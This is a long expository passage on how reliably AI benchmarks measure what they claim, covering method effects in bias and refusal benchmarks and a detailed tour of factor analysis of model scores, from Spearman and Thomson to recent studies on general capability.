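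A direct way to check is to rescore the same answers under a different rule. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) did this for GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks that ask AI agents to make software run faster. The benchmarks' official rankings of eight agents had a correlation of 0.452. Rescoring the SWE-fficiency results with a rule like GSO's, which counts how often an agent matches a reference solution, raised the correlation to 0.762. But applying SWE-fficiency's rule to the GSO results lowered it to 0.238, so using the same rule does not always make the rankings agree more. With only eight agents, a couple of swaps in the ranking can also change these correlations a lot.

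Desai and colleagues looked for method effects among their reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by format into multiple-choice questions, short answers checked against a key, and free text graded by another AI model. They then used a regression to estimate how well a shared format and a shared label each predicted agreement between two benchmarks, with the other held fixed. A shared format predicted agreement more strongly (coefficient 0.275) than a shared label did (0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by an AI model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared label no longer predicted greater agreement.

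These figures don't clearly separate the effect of format from the effect of label, because an AI model graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The apparent effect of AI grading could largely be the difference between declining harmful requests and answering questions correctly. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks, as we would expect if format affects the results. But choosing an option may also take a different ability from refusing a request. A better test would put the same refusal questions in both formats.

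Several bias benchmarks score gender and race separately, which allows a cleaner comparison. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. The researchers found the opposite. On average, the correlation between scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same type of bias from different benchmarks. This could be an effect of format, or the benchmarks could define bias differently.

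### A bias benchmark that follows reasoning

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) illustrates how a benchmark score can depend on something other than what the label names. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the AI model has to say who is strong. The right answer is "not answerable". A model that associates men with strength might choose John, but so might one that is merely bad at detecting missing information.

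Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. On average, the correlation was 0.15 higher in absolute value (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A better BBQ score might therefore mean that a new model is less biased, or just that it reads more carefully. This matters because OpenAI used BBQ accuracy as the only bias benchmark in its release of GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

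Despite this finding, BBQ may measure more than reasoning. The other bias benchmarks correlate poorly with one another, so even a good test of bias might correlate weakly with them. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks also rank AI models in much the same way, so BBQ scores may simply track general ability. The wrong answers would be more informative, because an unbiased AI model that reads carelessly should choose Maria about as often as John, while a biased one should favour John. BBQ has a separate bias score, but Desai and colleagues found that developers report accuracy more often.

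In DecodingTrust-Fair, a bias benchmark, AI models use details such as race, gender, age and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They score lower when their predictions differ more between groups. A model with more knowledge of actual income inequality may predict larger differences and so appear less fair. Models that ranked higher on knowledge benchmarks tended to rank lower on DecodingTrust-Fair, and this negative correlation was stronger than the correlation between DecodingTrust-Fair and other bias benchmarks.

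OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, kept its label under the same test because it agreed much more with other over-refusal benchmarks than with those for reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

### How to interpret agreement

Campbell and Fiske offer three explanations for why two tests of the same construct might disagree: neither test measures the construct, only one does, or the construct is not a single thing. Psychologists can sometimes choose between these by comparing a new test with one they already trust. Desai and colleagues could not, because few benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated. A low correlation between two bias benchmarks could therefore mean that one is bad or that they measure different things that people legitimately call bias.

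Evaluators can still make progress without a trusted benchmark. They could see the fault in bAbI by reading its questions, and rescoring showed how much the ranking of coding agents depended on the scoring rule. If two benchmarks still give conflicting results after such checks, their makers can compare definitions and give the scores different names if the definitions differ.

Benchmarks can also agree without measuring what their label says. *Benchmark^2* (2026) rates benchmarks partly by how closely their rankings of models match those of other benchmarks in the same domain, and counts an average above 0.7 as high. This can expose a broken benchmark, but it also gives higher ratings to benchmarks that share the others' faults. If most bias benchmarks gave higher scores for careful reading, a new one that measured only bias would get a low rating. A mathematics benchmark could also get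 a high rating just because models that are strong overall do well on it, as they do on history tests.

Benchmark makers should therefore also check whether their benchmark agrees less with tests of other constructs than with tests of the same one. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so the maker of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same AI models and compare the results with those from all the other benchmarks.

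## What structure do factor analyses find in benchmark scores?

Desai and colleagues compared 48 benchmarks two at a time, which makes 1,128 pairs. Factor analysis considers all the pairs together and looks for a few latent variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations. It began in 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated and proposed that a single general factor explained the correlations. Researchers have applied the method to AI models since 2023 and have reported between one and eight factors.

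### From a table of scores to factors

The analysis starts with a table of scores that has a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that easy and hard benchmarks count equally, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns.

Suppose there are four benchmarks, two for mathematics and two for reading. The two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.74, and so do the two reading benchmarks, but a mathematics benchmark and a reading benchmark correlate at only 0.24. Factor analysis describes each AI model's scores as

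x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of rescaled scores, f is the AI model's standing on each factor, and e is the part of each score that the factors leave unexplained. L is a table of loadings, which say how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, multiplying two benchmarks' loadings on each factor and adding up the products gives the correlation that the equation implies between them.

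The example needs only two factors. All four benchmarks have a loading of 0.7 on the first factor. On the second, the mathematics benchmarks have a loading of 0.5 and the reading benchmarks have a loading of −0.5. The implied correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74 between the two mathematics benchmarks and 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.24 between a mathematics benchmark and a reading benchmark.

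A benchmark's squared loadings add up to the share of its variance that the factors explain, called its shared variance or communality. Here that is 0.7² + 0.5² = 74% for each benchmark. The other 26% is unique variance, which includes random error and anything that only that benchmark tests, such as an unusual answer format.

Finding the loadings is called extraction. One common method, principal axis factoring, starts with an estimate of each benchmark's shared variance and finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. It then uses those loadings to improve the estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

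### How many factors to keep

An analyst can reproduce any set of correlations with enough factors, so they need a rule for when to stop adding them. Most rules use the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one dimension of the scores, in units where each benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues for four benchmarks add up to 4. In the example they are 2.22, 1.26, 0.26 and 0.26. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which here means the first two. A factor with a smaller eigenvalue accounts for less variance than a single benchmark, so it hardly summarizes the scores.

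Kaiser's rule can keep factors that reflect only chance, because eigenvalues average 1 and some exceed 1 even in a table of random numbers. Parallel analysis corrects for this by generating many random tables of the same size as the real one and keeping a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds most of the eigenvalues at the same rank in the random tables. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) used 500 random tables and required each factor to exceed the 95th percentile. The largest random eigenvalues are higher when there are fewer AI models, so weak factors are harder to establish in small samples.

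### Rotation

Other loadings fit the example equally well. Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees gives the mathematics benchmarks loadings of 0.85 and 0.14, and the reading benchmarks loadings of 0.14 and 0.85. These imply the same correlations and shared variance as the original loadings. The original loadings suggest a general ability plus a tendency to be better at mathematics than at reading, while the rotated ones suggest two separate abilities, and the correlations cannot show which description is right.

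Analysts usually choose a rotation that is easy to interpret, in which each benchmark loads strongly on as few factors as possible. Two popular methods are varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated, and oblimin, which lets them correlate. In the example, oblimin could give each benchmark a loading of 0.86 on its own factor and zero on the other, with a correlation of 0.32 between the mathematics and reading factors.

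### Principal component analysis

Many studies of AI models use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. PCA finds weighted sums of the scores, called components, that account for as much of the total variance as possible. It does not distinguish shared variance from unique variance. In the example, the first component accounts for 2.22/4, or about 56%, of the total variance, while the first factor before rotation accounts for 0.7², or 49%. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

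Kearns points out that using PCA to find capabilities amounts to assuming that benchmarks have no quirks of their own, such as instructions that confuse some AI models. In factor analysis, the term e can account for such quirks.

### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 AI models on 27 tasks from the HELM project. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose three factors by the Hull method, which balances goodness of fit against the number of factors, and rotated them with oblimin. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively. TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, and BBQ, the bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues later found to follow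 reasoning, loaded most strongly on the reasoning factor.

A sample of 29 AI models is very small for 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is best and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and found broadly similar groups of tasks.

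Scores on all three factors rose with model size. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50), a pattern that a single general factor could not produce.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) applied confirmatory factor analysis to results for 591 AI models on 12 tests, which had an average correlation of 0.73. In this method, the analyst decides beforehand which tests may load on which factors and then checks the fit. According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac tried to assign the tests to abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The version that did fit had a general factor, on which every test loaded,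 and one narrower factor that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

This is some evidence against applying the human categories to AI models, but it is not a strong test. Most of the 12 tests came from a single multiple-choice examination, MMLU, so their scores may correlate partly because the tests share a format.

### Eight factors, and one again

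Later studies have not agreed on the number of factors. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 AI models on 44 tasks, with three prompts for each task. They used principal axis factoring and chose the number of factors by Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. This produced eight factors, which they gave names such as long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

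The eight factors were stable. When Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the AI models, the factors turned by less than 14 degrees, and leaving out any one task turned them by at most 2.4 degrees. But some factors were weak. The highest positive loading on "social and ethical judgment" was 0.38, so the factor explained only about 14% of the variance even in that task. The researchers also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated, so whatever the 44 tasks had in common was divided among the eight, as in the rotated example above.

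They ran PCA on the same scores and found that the components after the first mostly did not match the factors. As an outside check, they compared both with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by people's votes. For 13 AI models, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ranking, while the PCA average reached only 0.28. The plain average of the task scores did better than either, at about 0.86. The factors may therefore help describe how AI models differ, but they are not necessary for predicting this overall ranking.

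Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied the same extraction method to the scores of 156 AI models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, which also produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, falls between these results. It applied PCA to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and to AI models with at least eight scores, filling in missing scores from similar AI models. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave a positive weight to every benchmark. The second was on the borderline of passing a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tests of AI agents, such as operating a computer, and negative weights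 to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five AI models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This split is some evidence that the second component is not due to chance, but it is weaker evidence than ten unrelated AI models would provide, because versions of Claude resemble one another.

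### How much of the general factor is size?

Because larger AI models tend to do better at nearly everything, parameter count could make benchmarks correlate even if they test unrelated capabilities. Both early studies found signs of this. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, and in Ilić and Gignac's data, parameter count accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the general factor. But neither study included parameter count in its factor equations.

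Kearns used a much larger sample, the scores of 4,395 AI models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open AI models. Rank correlations between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks about the properties of listed objects, and the lowest, 0.11, was between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying.

Kearns first fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from size, to each task:

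x = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(log n − β)]).

Here x is the accuracy, n is the number of parameters, and c is the accuracy that guessing would give. The formula is an item response curve with model size in place of ability, so β is the task's difficulty and α is its discrimination. Model size explained 52% of the variance on the task it predicted best and 12% on the task it predicted worst.

Subtracting the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy shows how much better or worse an AI model did than its size would suggest. The average correlation between these differences was 0.48, down from 0.64. Size explains part of the agreement between tasks, but among AI models of the same size, one that does well on one task still tends to do well on others. Parameter count leaves out the quantity and quality of the training data, which may explain some of the remaining correlation.

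Kearns then proposed a measurement model, the structured capabilities model, that combines scaling laws with factor analysis. For each AI model,

f = w log n + u and x′ = Lf + e.

The first equation says that size influences each capability in f, by an amount given in w, and that an AI model can also be better or worse than its size suggests, by u. The second is ordinary factor analysis, except that it uses transformed scores:

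x′ = β + (1/α) log[(x − c) / (1 − x)].

The transformation straightens the S-shaped curve of the scaling law. It stretches differences near the top of the scale, where further gains are harder, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%.

Kearns compared the structured capabilities model with alternatives that included ordinary factor analysis. Parallel analysis suggested five factors, and Kearns fitted four versions, with and without AI model size and with raw and transformed scores. On raw scores without size, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first of these began to rise among fairly small AI models, while the third was mostly present in the largest ones. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a different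 measurement model, also reports that skills improve with size in different ways.

Changing the scale of the scores, rather than including size, broke up the dominant factor. With transformed scores and no information about size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the structured capabilities model. The four versions therefore do not quite support Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusory stand-in for size.

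The fit statistics are mixed too. The version with transformed scores and no size did slightly better on the usual measures of how closely a measurement model reproduces the data. Its approximation error (RMSEA) was 0.062, against 0.068 for the structured capabilities model. The structured capabilities model did better on the Akaike information criterion (218,743 against 222,038), which rewards a high likelihood and penalises extra quantities to estimate. Lower is better on both measures. The structured capabilities model's advantage on the Akaike criterion shows that an AI model's size helps to account for its scores, but the general factor could still reflect more than size.

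The other rival, the observational scaling law that Ruan and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses principal components as the capabilities. To compare how well the two methods predict scores, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each AI model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the AI models in the bottom 80% on the left-out task to fit the relationship between those capabilities and the task score, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for the observational scaling law and 3.56 for a scaling law that used size alone.

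The structured capabilities model did better than the observational scaling law on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its overall advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap between their averages came from one task about sequences of events. Both methods outperformed model size alone by a larger margin, which suggests that the other 18 scores contain useful information that parameter count does not.

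### Why the number of factors differs

| Study | AI models | Tests or tasks | How the researchers chose the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of structures specified beforehand | 2, one of them general |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
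| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule used to decide how many factors to keep. A table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, the size of Maimon and colleagues' table, typically has more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1, so Kaiser's rule alone does little to exclude factors that arise by chance. Their stability checks provide some reassurance, but the random subsets they compared each contain 70% of the same AI models and so share most of their data. A parallel analysis of the same scores might well keep fewer than eight factors.

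The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement mainly to two other causes, changes in the population of AI models and sets of benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task. The choice of benchmarks can change how many factors an analysis finds. In the four-benchmark example, dropping one of the two reading benchmarks lowers the second eigenvalue from 1.26 to 0.87, so Kaiser's rule keeps one factor instead of two. The AI models read no better or worse than before, but most of the variation in reading now counts as unique variance, because a factor needs at least two benchmarks that share it.

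The 10 benchmarks in Haznitrama and colleagues' factor analysis were all standard ones that developers try to improve on. The same researchers also tested up to ten AI models on a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic pattern-completion test. Scores on it had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. That figure is very uncertain because there were so few models, but a set of benchmarks with several such puzzles could easily produce a second factor.

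The range of AI models in the sample also affects the result. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks, and warns that such figures depend on when the AI models were released. An AI model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, so all benchmarks produce similar rankings when the sample spans those years. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks when the AI models were all released within a few months of each other.

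Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimated the size of this effect for 19 AI models and five benchmarks. Removing each benchmark's trend over time lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. That share is still above the 40–60% that Krakauer gives as typical for tests on people. Krakauer also found that, on four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for eight AI models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for four released from September 2024 onwards. These are far too few models to show that the general factor is weakening.

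Large samples contain less information than their size suggests, because many of the AI models in them are near-copies. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, note that most of the thousands of AI models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are adaptations of a small set of base models. In an extreme case, a leaderboard might contain 200 slightly altered copies of a strong AI model and 200 of a weak one. The benchmarks would correlate almost perfectly with one another, but the 400 rows would contain little more information than two rows.

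Near-copies also make parallel analysis too lenient, because it treats every AI model as independent. With 19 benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue from random data is about 1.1 for 4,395 independent AI models but close to 2 for 100, so a weak factor could pass the first threshold and fail the second. Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies before their analysis, which cut their sample from 3,862 AI models to 591. Kearns removed only AI models with incomplete results, so the five factors may rest on far fewer independent cases than 4,395. Repeating the parallel analysis with one AI model from each family would show how many of the five still pass the threshold.

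## Does the structure of the scores reveal the structure of the capabilities?

Even if researchers settled these disagreements and always found the same factors in benchmark scores, each factor might not correspond to a separate capability inside AI models. Burnell and colleagues treat their three factors as three capabilities when they conclude that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". They also suggest building shorter benchmarks around those three abilities.

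Spearman made the same inference about people. He reasoned that if a general ability causes test scores, the scores will correlate in a particular pattern. He found that pattern in school grades and concluded that the general ability exists. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, calls this a logical fallacy, because something else could produce the same pattern. The pattern is evidence for a general ability only if it would be surprising without one.

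Part of the pattern would be unsurprising, because whenever all the tests in a set correlate positively with each other, the algebra guarantees a leading factor on which they all load positively. Shalizi's earlier essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) also examines how strong such a factor tends to be, using a thousand simulations that each assigned random positive correlations to five imaginary tests. A single factor described 47% of the variance on average, although no underlying ability had produced the correlations. The essay puts the typical figure for real intelligence tests at around a third.

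Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance in scores on 10 benchmarks, far more than random numbers would give. The benchmarks are therefore strongly correlated, but this result doesn't explain why.

### Ten thousand skills and one factor

In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a single factor can appear without a general ability. He simulated 36 boys taking ten tests by throwing 145 dice for each boy. Each test counted only certain dice. Of the 145, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 towards two to five tests each. One test used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

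Thomson threw 5,220 dice and built test scores from the results. No die counted towards more than half of the tests, so the tests had no general factor. He then applied Spearman's criterion, a figure that should be close to 1 if the tests share a general factor. It still came to 1.04, and to 1.01 on a stricter version.

Thomson had arranged those overlaps by hand. In his later model, described in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951), they arise by chance. Applied to benchmarks, the model assumes N independent skills, such as spotting a double negative or remembering a particular theorem. The level of each skill has a variance of 1 across AI models. Benchmark i draws on a share pᵢ of the skills, chosen at random, and an AI model's score is the sum of its levels in those skills.

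The score on benchmark i then has a variance of pᵢN, because it adds up pᵢN independent skills. Two benchmarks i and j will have about pᵢpⱼN skills in common, and only those make the two scores rise and fall together. The correlation is therefore

r = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ).

If there are 10,000 skills and benchmarks A, B and C use shares of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of them, then A uses 5,000 skills and B uses 7,000. About 3,500 skills are used by both, so the correlation between A and B is √(0.5 × 0.7) = 0.59. The correlation is √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.67 between A and C, and √(0.7 × 0.9) = 0.79 between B and C.

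In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 for A, √0.7 ≈ 0.84 for B and √0.9 ≈ 0.95 for C reproduce all three correlations exactly. The factor explains 70% of the variance on average. Yet the example contains nothing but 10,000 unrelated skills, each with a tiny effect.

Three benchmarks are an easy test, because an analyst can choose three loadings to match three correlations, and this works for almost any positive correlations. A fourth benchmark, D, makes the test harder, since there are now six correlations and only four loadings. One factor can fit only if

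r(A,B) × r(C,D) = r(A,C) × r(B,D) = r(A,D) × r(B,C).

Spearman took this pattern as proof of a general ability. If D has a share of 0.3, it correlates at 0.39 with A, 0.46 with B and 0.52 with C. Multiplying each of these correlations by the correlation between the other two benchmarks gives 0.31 in all three cases. Random sampling of skills produces this pattern for any four benchmarks, because each result equals the square root of the product of the four shares.

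Actual overlaps would differ a little from the expected ones, but with thousands of skills the difference is hard to detect. *g, a Statistical Myth* simulates 1,000 people taking 11 tests that draw on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which all the tests use. One factor described 48% of the variance in the first run and an average of 29% over a thousand repetitions. In the first run, a standard statistical test did not reject a single factor (p = 0.71). Shalizi concludes that the usual test of fit has little or no power to detect when Thomson's model, rather than a general factor, produced the data.

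In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) sides with Spearman, arguing that if any of Thomson's skills can contribute to any test, each one is already a piece of general ability, and the shares are just Spearman's loadings under another name. This argument is weaker against the dice experiment, where no die came close to counting towards every test, but it is partly right about the later model. The correlation between benchmark i and the total of all N skills is pᵢN/√(pᵢN × N) = √pᵢ, which is exactly the benchmark's loading. The factor therefore corresponds to how much skill an AI model has in total.

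An evaluator could reasonably call that total "general capability", but two AI models could reach the same total with quite different skills, just as two households can have the same wealth in different assets. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction. He claimed only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping narrower ones.

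### Abilities that strengthen one another

A single factor can also appear because separate abilities help one another to grow. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) compares this to a set of lakes. A biologist might find that some lakes are better than others in nearly every respect, from water quality to the variety of fish. This could happen because the parts of a lake's ecosystem support one another, without any single underlying quality making the whole lake better.

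They adapted equations that biologists use for interacting species. The level xᵢ of each ability changes over time as

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ.

Here aᵢ sets how fast the ability grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The symbol Σⱼ means adding up the help from all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute.

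Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew all the limits independently. When the abilities did not help one another, their final levels were uncorrelated. When every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05, the levels correlated at about 0.5 and a single factor fitted them well. Solving the 16 equations shows why:

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2S)/1.05,

where S is the sum of a person's 16 limits. Every ability depends partly on S, which produces a correlation of 0.51 between any two. One person may have a high S because of memory and another because of language, so the same position on the factor can have different causes. In this case, the researchers note, the mutualism model and a model with one factor are statistically equivalent. They imply the same correlations and have equally many quantities to estimate.

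The same equations can also produce several factors. The researchers divided the 16 abilities into four groups, with abilities helping each other strongly within a group (0.08) and weakly between groups (0.02). Four factors were then needed to explain the scores, although there were still 16 abilities with separate limits. Thomson's model can also produce several factors if benchmarks draw on several separate pools of skills. Burnell and colleagues' three factors might therefore come from three capabilities, three pools of many skills, or three groups of skills that AI models tend to learn together.

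Abilities could plausibly strengthen one another during AI training. A model that has learned to follow long passages may get more out of mathematics textbooks, and practice with proofs may help it to program. But plausibility is weak evidence, and the theory has had mixed success even with people. If abilities strengthen one another as children develop, the general factor should become stronger in childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this using the results of 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. It found only a weak increase up to about age ten, much or all of which could come from differences in the number of subtests at each age. The paper concludes that the results did not confirm the theory, but stresses the limits of the data. AI researchers could run a similar test on copies of models saved at intervals during training, although they would need copies from many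 separately trained models.

### One set of scores, many sets of factors

Rotation, which in the earlier example turned a general ability and a leaning towards mathematics into separate abilities for mathematics and reading, works for any factor analysis. In the equation x = Lf + e, if R is any rotation and Rᵀ reverses it, then

Lf = (LR)(Rᵀf).

The new loadings LR and the new factors Rᵀf give exactly the same scores as the old ones, so collecting more data does not help. Rohe and Zeng (2022) cite a 1956 proof that if the factors follow normal distributions, nothing in the data indicates where the axes belong. Other distributions can provide a clue. For example, if a few AI models have had intensive training in mathematics and the rest have had none, those few will stand out in one direction, which suggests drawing an axis there.

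An AI model in the earlier example might be one standard deviation above average in general ability and lean one standard deviation towards mathematics. After the rotation, the same model is 1.41 standard deviations above average in mathematical ability and exactly average in reading ability. Both descriptions predict a score 1.2 standard deviations above average on the mathematics benchmarks and 0.2 above average on the reading ones. But if the first describes the real causes of the scores, a developer who wanted to improve reading without changing the model's leaning would have to raise its general ability, which would also improve mathematics. If the second does, the developer could raise reading ability and leave mathematics almost unchanged.

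Burnell and colleagues report that another rotation method, varimax, gave very similar results to the one they used, so the choice between them matters little. But this agreement is little evidence that the axes match the real capabilities, because both methods look for axes on which each task loads strongly on few factors, and a task may draw on many capabilities.

Rotation leaves the number of factors unchanged, but even the right number of factors may not equal the number of capabilities. Shalizi cites a proof that any set of q factors implies the same averages and correlations as some mixture of q + 1 clusters. So one factor could reflect two kinds of AI model, as on the imaginary leaderboard of near-copies, and three factors could reflect four families of AI models.

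### Differences between AI models, and the workings of one

Factor analysis begins by rescaling each benchmark to an average of zero, which removes everything the AI models have in common. *g, a Statistical Myth* describes an analysis of ten attributes of cars, such as weight, engine size and number of passengers. The leading factor shows roughly whether a car is bigger or smaller than average. Including the number of wheels would have had no effect, because every car has four, even though no car could be driven without them. The leading factor also doesn't correspond to any part of a car, since no single part makes a car longer, heavier and more powerful.

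AI models also share essential parts. Kearns notes that practically all large language models use the Transformer, a neural network design from 2017. If a component of that design enabled every model to reason equally well, it might not produce a factor, even if the models could not reason without it. Conversely, a factor shows that models differ along some dimension, which need not match a component of any of them.

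Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a latent variable can cause test scores only in the sense that differences between people in the variable cause differences in their scores. That relation does not apply to an individual person, so researchers who want to explain one person's answers have to model the processes within that person. The psychologist Peter Molenaar has argued that the pattern of differences between people matches the pattern of changes within one person only under strict conditions, such as everyone following the same statistical model and that model staying the same over time.

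Weinberger objected that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. On this view, if intelligence causes test scores, a change in someone's intelligence should change that person's score. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind the use of latent variable models. Whichever of them is right, we cannot infer how a particular AI model works from correlations across AI models without a further assumption that links the two.

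Burnell and colleagues suggest, based on differences between AI models, that changing a model to improve one ability might impair others. Their evidence comes from comparing models with and without training to follow instructions. But most of the models they compared also differed in size, training data or developer. Their sample includes GPT-3 in four sizes and its instruction-trained version, InstructGPT, in the same four sizes. Comparing the two versions at each size would come much closer to showing what the training does to a model.

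Psychology has long studied how minds work in general separately from how people differ. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that joining the two requires models of the underlying mechanisms that also explain the differences between people. For AI models, this would mean using how the models work and learn to explain the factors that factor analysis only describes.

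### The population and the choice of tasks

Developers can make unrelated capabilities correlate by copying one another. Suppose cleaner data improves mathematics, longer training documents improve reading, and each improvement is present in half of all AI models. If developers adopt the two independently, mathematics and reading will not correlate. If they copy whole training recipes, so that 80% of AI models have both improvements or neither, the improvements will correlate at 0.6. Mathematics and reading scores that depended only on these improvements would also correlate at 0.6 and produce a common factor.

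Thomson discusses a similar argument that Bronson Price made about people in 1936. If people choose partners who are about as good as themselves overall, otherwise unrelated traits will tend to correlate in their children. Copying the recipe with the best average across all benchmarks, as a developer might, has much the same effect.

Shared training data can also make scores correlate. If one large website contains both chemistry questions and logic puzzles, AI models that trained on it may do better at both. To rule this out, an analyst would need to know what each AI model had trained on. For 10 of Burnell and colleagues' 29 AI models, even the amount of training text was unknown. The 29 were also not very independent of one another, since 21 of them came from OpenAI, Cohere or AI21.

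Selecting AI models for an analysis can have the opposite effect and create an apparent trade-off. Suppose that two capabilities are uncorrelated and normally distributed, and an analyst keeps only the half of the models with the higher totals. A model that is weak in one capability is then included only if it is strong in the other, and the correlation falls from zero to about −0.47. A leaderboard limited to the strongest models could therefore make it seem that being good at one thing makes a model worse at another.

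Thomson also showed that selection can produce entirely new factors. He thought the selection of people would rarely differ enough between psychological experiments to cause such drastic changes. This is less reassuring for AI models, whose population can change substantially within a year and whose developers choose training to improve benchmark scores.

The factors also depend on which tasks are included. Burnell and colleagues started with 34 tasks and kept 27, dropping some for missing scores and others because they had no clear connection to a cognitive ability. The language modelling factor depended on only four of the 27, which had loadings between 0.80 and 1.00, while no other task loaded above 0.45. Without those four tasks, the factor would have disappeared, though the AI models would have been just as good at predicting text. At least three of the four measured next-word prediction,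 so the factor may partly be a method effect.

### What a stable factor would show

A realist, who takes a factor to stand for a real property, has a good reply to some of these objections. A factor that keeps appearing in different populations and with different sets of tests is unlikely to be an accident of any one of them, and a common cause would explain why it recurs. Van der Maas and colleagues, who offer an alternative to the general factor, accept that mental tests correlate positively in many populations, regardless of the exact tasks.

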